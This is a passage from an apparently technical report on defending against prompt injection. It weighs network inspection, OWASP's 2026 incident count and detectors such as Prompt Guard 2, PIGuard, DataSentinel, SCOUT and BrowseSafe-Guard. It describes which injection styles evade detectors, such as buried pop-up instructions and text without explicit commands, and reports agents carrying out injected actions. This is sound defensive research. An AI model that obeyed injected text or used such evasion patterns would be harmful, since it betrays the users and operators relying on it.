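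Application owners also have few ways to change the model. Most rent it, so they can't retrain it to separate instructions from data, and a company whose staff use a finished chatbot can't even edit the system prompt. An inspector is one of the few controls such a company can add itself. Jain and Garg, making Microsoft's sales argument, also argue that protection becomes fragmented when each team builds its own safeguards and employees use services outside any team's control. They offer the network as a "shared enforcement point". Their claim is reasonable, since a single policy saves work, but any mistake in that policy will also apply to every application at once.

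Finally, an inspector keeps a record. If an employee reports a strange answer on Friday, an investigator with logs can look for the text that caused it and check whether the same text reached anyone else. The provider of a hosted chatbot may have such logs, but its customers often do not. The record is useful even when the detector fails, if the inspector logs the prompts it allowed as well as those it blocked. However, the inspector can record only the traffic that passes through it. A network log of the recruiter's request would contain the candidate's web address but not the hidden instruction.

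The analyst firm Gartner calls this kind of product "AI runtime inspection and enforcement". It is one layer in Gartner's framework for AI trust, risk and security management, alongside layers for governing AI systems and the information they use. The category includes injection detection and any other check on what an AI system reads, produces or does while running, as well as the ability to act on the results. Its inclusion in the framework is a sign that companies are buying and selling such products, but does not show how many attacks they stop.

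### The objections and the costs

David C wrote in a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that no product fully mitigates the risk of prompt injection. Ye and colleagues traced injection to the way models confuse who is speaking. In remarks that appear in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), they expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models come to perceive roles properly. They also worry about text that looks innocuous and shifts a model's state only slightly. A detector trained to recognise hidden commands would find little to flag in such text.

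According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises designers in its 2026 list to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually be bypassed, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes a shorter version of this advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that security teams should put enforceable controls around what AI systems can access, decide and do.

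Several practitioners whom ReversingLabs interviewed about the list would shift their spending accordingly. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth would spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach, using short-lived credentials that grant access only to what the task needs. If a deceived agent can reach one record instead of the whole database, Hayes says, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". FusionAuth sells login and access management software, so the advice suits its business, but OWASP recommends the same.

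Larry Maccherone of Lumenize objects to controls more generally, saying that you cannot inspect your way to a secure agent. Ordinary software is fixed, so a reviewer can approve it in advance, whereas an agent's behaviour is new on every run. Maccherone prefers systems that sense failures quickly and adapt. This is a strong objection to approving agents before release. It is less convincing against run-time inspection, which examines each prompt as it arrives. A system that senses failures quickly would also need something very like an inspector to detect them.

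These critics show that inspection should not be the only safeguard where a single miss would be disastrous, but they don't show that it is useless. For an agent that can pay invoices unattended, the limit on its payments matters far more than the quality of its detector.

Even as an extra layer, inspection has drawbacks, and privacy is the most obvious one for a product like Entra's. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels with their managers. TLS inspection lets the employer's security service read these conversations, and logs kept for investigations may preserve them. An administrator can exempt certain sites from decryption, but then the inspector cannot examine prompts sent there. Decryption also concentrates risk in the signing certificate and the logs. Anyone who gained control of the certificate could impersonate almost any website to the company's laptops, and anyone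 who broke into the logs could read what the staff had asked.

Delay depends on how the application uses the model. If a check takes a fifth of a second, a person typing questions would hardly notice, but an agent that calls the model 50 times during a task would take ten seconds longer. When several detectors run in parallel, as Jain and Garg describe, the application waits only for the slowest one, but somebody still has to pay for the computing power that each one uses.

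Entra's first cost is licensing. Müller lists Entra ID P1 or P2, plus either Entra Internet Access or the larger Entra Suite. According to Microsoft's *Verify Global Secure Access Readiness for AI Workloads*, a company that already routes and decrypts its internet traffic through the service needs little more than a quick check, while one that doesn't must set this up for all its web traffic before it can inspect prompts. By contrast, Microsoft's guidance on monitoring models in Azure rates both the effort and the effect on users as low, because an administrator only has to switch on a plan and confirm that it covers the right systems and sends alerts to the right place.

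False alarms are also a problem for employees, because the service blocks their harmless requests. How serious the problem is depends on error rates, which cannot be determined from a vendor's description.

### OWASP's incident count

A buyer weighing these costs would want to know how often prompt injections cause harm. OWASP's 2026 list is the first edition to use incident data, and that data does not obviously support putting prompt injection at the top.

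The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Classifiers identified 6,639 of them (86%) with enough detail to sort into categories. OWASP combined the result with a vote by practitioners, weighting the vote at 75% and the incidents at 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders wanted to keep one noisy year of data from overriding the judgement of hundreds of people.

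The vote put prompt injection first, and with these weights a strong vote can outweigh even an incident count too low for the top ten. In a simplified example where each risk gets a score from 0 to 1 on each measure, a risk with a perfect vote and no incidents would score 0.75. A rival with the highest possible incident score would still need more than 0.67 in the vote to overtake it. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and it finished seventh.

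OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". But this explanation would fit almost any count. OWASP cites the shortage of injections in the databases as a sign of the effort that the danger calls for, but it could also have cited a large number as proof of the danger. Testing the idea would require figures that do not depend on successful attacks becoming public, such as the number of attempts against similar applications with and without defences, and how many succeeded in each group.

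Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, the second-ranked risk on the list. If such effort kept incidents out of the databases, there should be a gap between the vote and the recorded incidents for leaks too, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the two correspond closely. This suggests that effort alone does not explain the low count for prompt injection. The comparison isn't decisive, because many leaks are accidents that need no attacker to get past a defence, such as an employee entering confidential data, and data-protection laws require companies to report some leaks.

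Wilson, however, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, successful attacks should become more common, unless other safeguards prevent the harm or attackers have so far found easier ways to make money. Both are possible, and the incident count is not enough to distinguish between them.

The way incidents are classified may also make prompt injection look rarer than it is. EchoLeak was both a prompt injection and a leak of sensitive information, and a system that gives each incident a single category would have to choose between them. The definitions may lead classifiers to choose the consequence over the cause. Respan, a company that sells tests for AI agents, summarises OWASP's third-ranked risk, excessive agency, as covering damaging actions "regardless of what caused the model to misbehave".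 An injected instruction that made an agent delete files would fit that category. If OWASP's classifiers sorted such cases by outcome, they would undercount injection regardless of what defenders did.

Injections are also hard to notice. A stolen document may leave only a broken image on a screen, while a wrong answer is visible to the person who acts on it, which may help explain why misinformation ranks so high in the record. A vulnerability database would also seldom include an attack on an application that a company built for its own use, because it lists flaws in products that researchers have found and vendors have acknowledged.

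Vendors have turned OWASP's cautious explanation into a stronger claim. Invicti, which sells application-security testing, writes that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working". But exploits can be missing from a public database for reasons unrelated to whether defenses blocked them. OWASP also has commercial supporters, and the new sponsors it thanked in September 2026 include WitnessAI, which sells security controls for AI. This does not discredit OWASP's list, but it is a reason to check the voters' judgement against data.

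The count is therefore weak evidence. It does not show that injection is the most damaging risk in practice, and because of how the records arise, it does not show that injection is rare either. Even if the defence effect is real, the data do not show which defence caused it. Companies that report few injections may have good detectors, or they may have given their models access to very little data worth stealing and no systems that an attacker could damage.

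## Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and DataSentinel, three ways to build a detector

The simplest detector is a set of rules, usually regular expressions, which are patterns that match a phrase and small variations on it. If any rule matches, the inspector raises an alarm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Send a SCOUT First* that a rule-based scanner takes well under a millisecond, while a large model takes about a second and a half to judge the same text. An administrator can also read a rule and see why it raised an alarm, which is much harder with a trained model.

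However, rewording gets around many rules. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the rules of the open-source tool prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks from three collections that were not used to design it. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to abandon its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler indirect injections, which contain no such phrase. On a small public test set from the company deepset, the reported score corresponds to catching one attack out of 60.

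Munirathinam also tried a looser matching method, borrowed from DNA sequence comparison, that lines up each text with known attacks and gives partial credit for synonyms. It caught about 14 of the 60 attacks. In another test, it flagged 13 of 339 harmless sentences, while the plain rules flagged three. The number of attacks it caught fell from 19 out of 20 to none when the attacker knew its table of synonyms.

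### Prompt Guard 2

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise wording that nobody put on a list. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both are much smaller than the models they protect, which usually have billions.

The classifier first splits the text into tokens. DeBERTa, an open model from Microsoft that Meta used as its starting point, then turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the tokens around it. The word "ignore" therefore gets different numbers in a command and in a question. A final layer reduces all this to two numbers, b for "benign" and m for "malicious", and a standard formula converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

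`score = e^m / (e^b + e^m)`

If b is 3.5 and m is −3.5, the score is 1 / (1 + e⁷), or about 0.001. Meta's developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, reports that score for the greeting "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a crude attack.

Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first version of Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped that label because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". The narrower definition should reduce false alarms, but it leaves out some real attacks. For example, the polite email asking for sales figures doesn't explicitly try to override any instructions, so Prompt Guard 2 would probably let it through.

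The classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 380 English words. Meta advises splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. The segments should probably overlap, because a boundary could otherwise split an injection into two parts that don't look suspicious on their own.

Meta trained the classifier on public collections of harmless text and known attacks, plus its own injections, including some from its attempts to defeat earlier versions. It also added a penalty to the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. An ordinary loss keeps falling as a classifier becomes more certain about harmless examples it already gets right, so training can fit the classifier too closely to those examples. The penalty discourages this using a quantity called energy, normally defined as −log(eᵇ + eᵐ), where b and m are the classifier's two outputs. Energy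 becomes strongly negative when either output is very large.

Meta compared the versions by setting each one's threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts and then measuring recall. The first version caught 21.2% of attacks, the new 86-million-parameter model 97.5% and the smaller one 88.7%. The first version's recall was low even though its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, was 0.987. Enough harmless texts had very high scores that flagging only 1% of harmless texts required a threshold above the scores of almost four in five attacks.

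These figures come from a private test of direct jailbreaks in English. Meta built it from different datasets than the ones used in training, so it tests some ability to generalise, but it contains no instructions hidden in emails or web pages. AgentDojo is closer to testing for those, because it simulates an environment in which injections reach an agent through its tools. When Meta allowed each detector to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks, the smaller one 78.4%, and a widely used open-source detector from the company Protect AI 22.2%. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 takes 19 milliseconds per segment on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 92 for the larger one, but it is weaker in languages other than English.

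### PIGuard and the word "ignore"

A classifier learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless texts in its training data, and sometimes that is a single word. In an example from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), Protect AI's detector labelled a programmer's harmless question as an injection: "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?"

Like Prompt Guard 2, this detector is built on DeBERTa, which uses attention weights to determine how much each token contributes to the result. In this sentence, it put an extremely high weight on "ignore", which is common in injections because attackers often tell a model to ignore its instructions. The words "can I", "warning" and "code" make it clear that the programmer is asking permission to ignore a compiler's warning, but the detector gave them too little weight to change its classification.

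Li and Liu call this error over-defense. They built their own detector, InjecGuard, to avoid it. Its weights were spread across the whole sentence, and it correctly classified the sentence as harmless. They published the detector in 2025, with Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, under the new name PIGuard.

To measure over-defense they made a test set called NotInject. They ranked every word by how often it occurred in a collection of harmless prompts and again in a collection of attacks, then subtracted one rank from the other:

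`Δr(w) = rank of w among harmless prompts − rank of w among attacks`

A word that ranked 2,000th in the harmless prompts and 50th in the attacks would have a rank difference of 1,950, making it a likely trigger. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed irrelevant words from the list, and three people with security expertise rated the rest, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked all 339 by hand.

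Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a detector's accuracy on it is the share it lets through. The first version of Prompt Guard let through 0.9%, or three sentences, while Deepset's detector let through 5.3% and Protect AI's 56.6%. Protect AI's detector let through 76% of the sentences with one trigger word but only 46% of those with three, which supports the explanation that the trigger words cause the errors. Li and Liu compare these results with the 50% expected from random guessing, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%. LlamaGuard 3, a larger Meta model built to catch harmful content, let through 99.7% of NotInject but caught only 28% of attacks.

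The remedy starts with an ordinary classifier trained on public data. Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless texts containing random combinations of those tokens, and Li and Liu added these texts to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The final training set contained about 61,000 harmless texts and 15,700 injections.

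| Share classified correctly | Before the remedy | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NotInject | 64.3% | 87.3% |
| Other harmless prompts | 81.4% | 85.7% |
| Attacks (recall) | 76.0% | 77.4% |

Retraining from scratch mattered. When they merely continued training the existing classifier on the new examples, its accuracy on NotInject rose only to 68.1%.

They named the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", but their own experiments show that reducing over-defense lowers recall. The results above come from a run that generated 1,000 extra harmless texts. With 2,000, accuracy on NotInject rose to 92.6% and recall fell to 71.1%; with 500, accuracy was 74.6% and recall 80.6%. They chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the test data, so the reported average is probably a little too high.

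Results on NotInject may also overstate the improvement. PIGuard was not trained on the test sentences, but the same model wrote them and the extra training texts, using the same kind of prompt. On a separate set of difficult harmless prompts, the remedy raised accuracy from 87.9% to 91.2%, a gain of 3.3 points compared with 23 on NotInject.

### DataSentinel's secret task

Known-answer detection replaces the question "does this text look like an attack?" with a practical test of whether the text can distract a model. The inspector asks a separate model, called the detection model, to repeat a random secret key while ignoring the text that follows, and then adds the suspect text. If the key appears in the output, the text passes. If it is missing, the detection model has probably followed an instruction in the text. In symbols, the inspector flags a text x when

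`k ∉ g(s ‖ x)`

where g is the detection model, s the instruction to repeat the key, k the key, and ‖ means that one text follows another.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *DataSentinel* with a film review. When given only the review, their detection model repeated the seven-letter key. They then added an instruction to rate the sentiment of a second, scathing review, and the model answered "negative". The key was missing from the answer, so the text counted as contaminated. Because each key is random, an attacker cannot simply include it in the injection.

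The method needs a detection model that is vulnerable to injections, because one that resists them will repeat the key and miss the attack. A miss would be harmless if the application's model were sure to resist too, but the two models do different tasks, and a text that fails against one can succeed against the other. Liu and colleagues showed this with a model hardened by StruQ, the training method that separates instructions from data. Used as a detection model, it missed 99% of attacks designed to evade it. About 5% of the missed attacks still took over the same model when it did its normal task.

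DataSentinel therefore trains the detection model to be more vulnerable to injection. The training is a game against a simulated attacker, who looks for a contaminated text that meets two conditions: the detection model still repeats the key, and the application's model carries out the injected task. The defender then adjusts the detection model so that it loses the key on those texts but still repeats it on clean ones. Leaving out the task instructions for readability, the objective is:

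`min over g: average of [ max over x′: −ℓ(k, g(x′)) − α·ℓ(y, f(x′)) ] + β · average of ℓ(k, g(x))`

Here x is a clean text, x′ is a contaminated one, f is the application's model and y is the output the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is small when a model's output is close to the target. The attacker maximises the expression in brackets, which makes both of its losses small. The defender minimises the whole expression, which makes the key hard to recover from contaminated texts and easy to recover from clean ones. The constants α and β set the balance between the goals.

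In practice the two sides take turns. Three rounds on 500 short news texts were enough to train a detection model with 7 billion parameters. The training took about three hours on one graphics card, and renting the card for that time would have cost 90 cents.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven kinds of task, such as summarising text and detecting spam, and on nine existing types of attack. It missed at most 7% of attacks in any combination of tasks. It raised one false alarm on 700 clean texts, though with a sample of that size the true rate could be up to about 0.8%. Known-answer detection without the special training flagged as many as 10% of clean texts on some tasks. A check took about 1.6 seconds, while the application's model took 15.3 seconds to do its task. A version of DataSentinel with 1 billion parameters took 0.7 seconds and performed almost as well.

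They also tested attacks by someone who knew how the detector worked but didn't know the key. The detector missed at most 6% of these attacks on six of the seven tasks, but 87% on the seventh, in which both the application and the attacker wanted a sentiment rating. If an application already rates reviews, misleading text in a review may be enough to get a better rating, and such text contains no separate instruction to distract the detection model. The invoice with a fraudster's account number poses the same problem.

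The very low false-positive rate also depends on the kind of text. Most of the clean samples were short sentences or messages without instructions. In an office mailbox full of ordinary requests, DataSentinel could raise many more false alarms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the detector more context, such as the chat history.

### Why scores fall on new data

Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel both did much worse on attacks against web agents, which browse sites and fill in forms for their users. The benchmark *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes 991 pieces of hostile text from five published attacks and 2,707 harmless pieces of the same kinds. None of the detectors had been trained on such attacks. Two of DataSentinel's developers took part in the study, so there is little reason to suspect bias against their detector.

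The table shows recall for Prompt Guard 2, DataSentinel and PromptArmor. PromptArmor uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to check whether a text contains a malicious instruction.

| Hostile text | Pieces | Prompt Guard 2 | DataSentinel | GPT-4o judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden page elements with an explicit instruction | 62 | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Other page text with an explicit instruction | 114 | 0% | 86% | 96% |
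| Emails and messages | 31 | 0% | 39% | 55% |
| Forum posts and issue reports | 84 | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Image captions with an explicit instruction | 94 | 13% | 10% | 40% |
| Pop-ups that surround the instruction with other text | 216 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Captions and page elements without an explicit instruction | 390 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 991 | 9.3% | 18.2% | 27.7% |

False alarms were rare, at 0.4% of harmless pieces for Prompt Guard 2, 1.1% for DataSentinel and 0.1% for the GPT-4o judge. A lower threshold would not have solved the problem, because the detectors with an adjustable threshold barely ranked attacks above harmless texts. Their AUC was between 0.52 and 0.61, and random scores would produce 0.5.

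Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to the detectors' reliance on explicit instructions. This explains the misses among the 390 pieces (39% of the total) that contain none. But of the other 601, Prompt Guard 2 caught only 12%, DataSentinel 30% and the judge 46%. Pop-ups account for many of these misses because they bury the instruction in other text. Prompt Guard 2 caught every hidden page element but none of the forum posts, although both contain explicit instructions, so the form of an attack also matters.

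In the same study, a simple classifier trained on general injections caught none of the forum posts. After training on half of those posts, it caught 90% of the rest, but still none of the other attacks. It had learned to recognise one style of attack, and the others were written differently.

This is hard to notice in an ordinary evaluation, which trains and tests a detector on separate parts of each dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and found that a classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five only harmless text. A detector can therefore score well on them without learning what an attack is, for example by learning that text formatted like a certain company's old emails is harmless. Fomin's detectors, which read a model's internal state, had an AUC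 of 0.996 in the ordinary evaluation. When Fomin kept whole datasets out of training and tested on those, the AUC fell to 0.912.

Classifiers that read only the text have the same problem. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a detector trained on deepset's training data caught 98.3% of the injections in deepset's test set. Protect AI's classifier and the study's own classifier each caught fewer than half. A buyer who saw only the 98.3% figure would have little idea how well the detector would work on their company's emails. One response is to train the detector on text from the place where it will be used, such as real web pages for a browser agent. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on each application's own data.

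False alarms add up over a web page just as they do over a long document. *WAInjectBench* combined five text detectors, raising an alarm if any of them did. Recall rose to 30.8%, and the combination flagged 2.5% of harmless forum posts and issue reports. Pages in that collection contained 6.7 of these texts on average. If the errors are independent, about 15.5% of harmless pages would raise an alarm.

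### Large models as judges

The GPT-4o judge had the best recall of any single text detector on web attacks. A judge of this kind needs no training on examples of injections, can consider what a sentence means in context, and can often explain its verdict. However, it is slow, and injections can target the judge itself.

How well a judge works depends heavily on the model. In the DataSentinel experiments, Liu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, whether a text contained injected instructions. It flagged between 89% and 100% of the clean texts, depending on the task, which makes it useless as a filter. GPT-4o did much better in Li and Liu's tests, catching 79% of attacks and passing 87% of the NotInject texts. PIGuard did almost as well, at 77% and 87%, and took 15 milliseconds per text, compared with 7.9 seconds for GPT-4o.

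That comparison favors PIGuard, but the results were very different on SCOUT-450, a test set of 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs. Zhang and colleagues built it and deliberately included many attacks that hide their purpose.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Time for all 450 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 65.1% | 26.7% | 0.1 s |
| DeBERTa classifier | 23.1% | 32.8% | 9 s |
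| PIGuard | 9.8% | 63.6% | 203 s |
| GPT-4o judge | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |
| GPT-5.1 judge | 16.9% | 7.2% | 659 s |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 s |

PIGuard missed fewer attacks than GPT-4o but flagged nearly two-thirds of the harmless inputs, so on unfamiliar text it still had the over-defense problem it was designed to fix. GPT-5.1, the newer of the two judges, missed more attacks and flagged more harmless inputs than GPT-4o. Both GPT models are well behind the best models now available, so the table is a poor guide to how a current model would do as a judge.

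### SCOUT, which chooses a detector for each input

The last row of the table covers SCOUT, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2026. The system runs lightweight detectors where they are likely to be right and uses a large model only when it seems necessary.

Before deployment, every available detector examines the same 400 example texts, and SCOUT records whether each verdict was right and how long it took. When a new input arrives, SCOUT finds the ten most similar examples, comparing the structure of the possible injection, not its topic. A small language model then uses the detectors' records on those ten examples to predict which detectors will be right about the new input and how long each will take.

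The lightweight detectors that SCOUT predicts will be right then run in parallel and vote. Detectors with better records get larger weights, and v is the weighted share of votes for "attack". If the weighted share for either verdict reaches a threshold τ, SCOUT returns that verdict. Otherwise, SCOUT runs the large model, but only if it predicts that the large model will be right.

Suppose three detectors with weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 examine an email. The first two classify it as an attack and the third as harmless, so v is 1.6 / 2.0, or 0.8. With τ at 0.75, SCOUT blocks the email straight away. With τ at 0.875, the setting used in the table, v is too low and the email goes to GPT-4o. An operator can lower τ to reduce delays and model provider bills. Because SCOUT predicts how long each route will take, the operator can choose a value in advance that fits a time budget.

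SCOUT took 40% less total time than asking GPT-4o about every input and cut missed attacks from 30 to 16, but it raised false alarms from 4 to 14. More than half of the inputs in this test are attacks, which makes the trade-off look better than it would in most applications. At the same rates, 10,000 harmless emails would produce about 720 false alarms with SCOUT and 210 with GPT-4o alone.

Much of SCOUT's improvement comes from combining lightweight detectors with a judge, and less comes from the prediction. The full system missed 16 attacks, compared with 23 for a version without the predictor and 20 for one that weighted every detector's vote equally. These are small differences, of seven and four attacks, in a test of 255.

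Zhang and colleagues then tested SCOUT on three other benchmarks, with the same settings and one more detector in its pool. On BIPIA, it beat the GPT-4o judge in every respect and took 309 seconds, compared with the judge's 1,654. Some of SCOUT's training examples came from BIPIA, though the researchers removed any that overlapped with the test. IHEval, which sets instructions of different authority against each other, was not used to train SCOUT. On that benchmark, SCOUT missed 13.8% of attacks, compared with 0.8% for the judge, but flagged only 17.4% of harmless inputs, compared with 37.4%. Most of the lightweight detectors were close to guessing on IHEval, and choosing among them can't help much when none of them detects the attack. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the way SCOUT chooses detectors.

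To see what happened after a miss, they passed the undetected attacks to a small agent with simulated tools and counted how often it carried out the injected action. With no detector, it did so in 252 of 255 cases. With SCOUT in front of it, 16 attacks reached the agent, and all 16 succeeded.

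## BrowseSafe++ and detection on real web pages

The web attacks that Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel missed came from published research, and website owners or strangers who post injections may write them differently. For *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore built a test mostly from injections they had found on live websites, and trained a detector on the same collection. The team came from Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, and the team could draw on pages that a working browser agent had read for its users.

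BrowseSafe++ contains 38,675 pairs of pages. Each pair consists of a page containing an injection and, as a control, the same page without it. The injections in 32,187 pairs come from live websites. The other 6,488 pairs reuse software-generated injections from the earlier benchmark in *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025).

### From a live page to a pair

The collection covers pages that the agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. A classifier already running in the product flagged about 603,000 of them. The team added a sample of up to 3,000 pages a day that matched any of 25 keyword patterns. After removing duplicates, they had about 1.09 million candidates.

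Three large models then judged each candidate twice. The team kept a page only if it received at least four of the six votes for containing an instruction that tried to redirect an agent, and 58,036 pages (5.3%) passed. This is rare evidence of how an inspector performs on live traffic. Even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier's alarms rather than the keyword sample, only about one in ten of those alarms would have been real.

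Real pages contain private information, so Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the text around each injection, inventing new names, brands and prose but keeping the layout. The team then inserted the original injection, word for word, into the rewritten page. Agents differ in which form of a page they read, so the team produced every page in four: HTML, the code a browser receives; Markdown, lightly formatted text; an accessibility tree, the structured list of page elements that browsers provide for screen readers; and a screenshot.

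Another model checked that the injection appeared in all four forms. If it did not, the team moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again, so the injections keep their wording from live websites but not always their original position. This check probably also changed the mix of attacks. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that about 87% of the injections they collected from the public web were invisible to a person. Many were in code comments or in the headers that a server sends with a page. In BrowseSafe++, comments, hidden text and similar places account for about 8% of the attacks. Some of the difference may reflect what agents actually encounter, since an agent often never sees a page's headers.

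### Why the pages come in pairs

If a team took its attacked pages from forums and its harmless pages from news sites, a detector could get a perfect score by learning to recognise forums. Detectors do learn such shortcuts. Fomin found that standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The gap was also large for datasets that contained both attacks and harmless text, so collecting the two from the same place is not enough to close it.

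Pairing a page that contains an injection with an otherwise identical clean page removes the shortcut more thoroughly. For example, a recipe page might appear once with an injection in the comments and once without it. The subject, layout and other comments are the same in both versions, so the detector can't use them to tell the two apart. Both versions also contain the recipe's own commands, such as preheating the oven or ignoring the foam. A detector that treated every command as an attack would get half the pages wrong, so the pairs discourage the behavior that causes the false alarms PIGuard was meant to prevent.

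Pairing may leave a different shortcut. Because a model rewrote nearly everything else, the injection is often the only long passage in its original words. A detector could learn to notice the change in style, which would be missing from a live page that nobody has rewritten. Inserting an untouched harmless passage into the control pages would be one way to check for this, but Chen and colleagues do not report such a test.

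### The training objective

BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, each with 0.8 billion parameters. For a page x, the detector gives a score f(x), which can be any number. A higher score means that the page looks more like an attack. With x⁺ as the attacked page and x⁻ as its control, training minimises

`L = ½ [ BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0) ] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))`

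The bracketed part is an ordinary classification loss. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is small when an attacked page has a high positive score or a harmless page has a strongly negative one. The last part compares the two pages. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is very negative and grows steadily when z is positive. The penalty therefore shrinks as the attacked page's score rises above the control's. The margin m, set to 0.5, is how far the attacked page's score should exceed the control's, and λ, set to 0.75 for the text detector, weights the comparison.

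Suppose that early in training the recipe page scores 2.0 with the injection and 1.5 without it. The detector misclassifies the control, and the injection has changed the score only slightly. The classification part is 0.91 and the comparison part is 0.75 × 0.69, or 0.52, for a total of 1.43. If further training moves the scores to 3.0 and −2.0, the total falls to 0.10.

The comparison makes the detector less likely to rely on a page's topic. If being a recipe adds 1.8 to a page's score, it adds 1.8 to both pages' scores, and the amount cancels when the formula subtracts one from the other, leaving only the effect of the injection. Chen and colleagues do not report how well the detector performs without this term, so it is unknown how much of its success comes from the comparison.

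The text detector is trained on the passage around each injection and the matching passage from the control. In use, the injection's location is unknown, so the detector scores overlapping 512-token windows and keeps the highest score.

### Results on HTML

The team trained on 29,500 pairs and tested on the other 9,175. It summarised the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

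`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

The harmonic mean is close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. The invented detector in the first section, with 83% precision and 90% recall, has an F1 of about 87%.

The table gives results for the HTML pages. The recall figures follow from the F1, accuracy and false-positive rate that Chen and colleagues report.

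| Detector | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 98% | 1.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 97% | 14.32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (pages it answered) | 90.44 | 90% | 6.53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 98% | 20.99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 80% | 4.03% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 | 98% | 66.92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 11% | 1.41% |

Several of the large models recognised nearly every attack but also flagged some harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra flagged one harmless page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only one in 25 but missed a fifth of the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the harmless ones. Counting each refusal as an alarm raises its false-positive rate to 23.57%.

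The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it was trained on thousands of pages from the same pipeline and its threshold was tuned for HTML. The large models had only general instructions for detecting injections, and nearly all answered yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust. Zhang and colleagues conceded in the first BrowseSafe study that most of the models they compared would match or beat their detector after training on the same data. The new results therefore support training on relevant pages more than they support using small models.

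BrowseSafe-Guard, the small model, costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics processor, while the frontier models cost between $18.95 and $180.61. The small model scores an HTML page in about a fifth of a second.

### Markdown, accessibility trees and screenshots

On the other two text forms, the lead over GPT-6 Astra shrinks to less than two points. BrowseSafe-Guard's F1 was 93.26 on Markdown and 92.98 on accessibility trees, with false-positive rates of 7.40% and 5.77%. GPT-6 Astra's F1 stayed between 91.30 and 91.55 on all three forms. The trained detector evidently uses something in HTML that the conversion removes. This could be a legitimate clue, such as code that hides text from the reader, or a trace of how the team inserted the injections, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

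On HTML, a stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate to 0.83% and recall only slightly, to about 97%. On Markdown, a threshold strict enough to lower the false-positive rate to 0.88% also cuts recall from about 94% to 84%.

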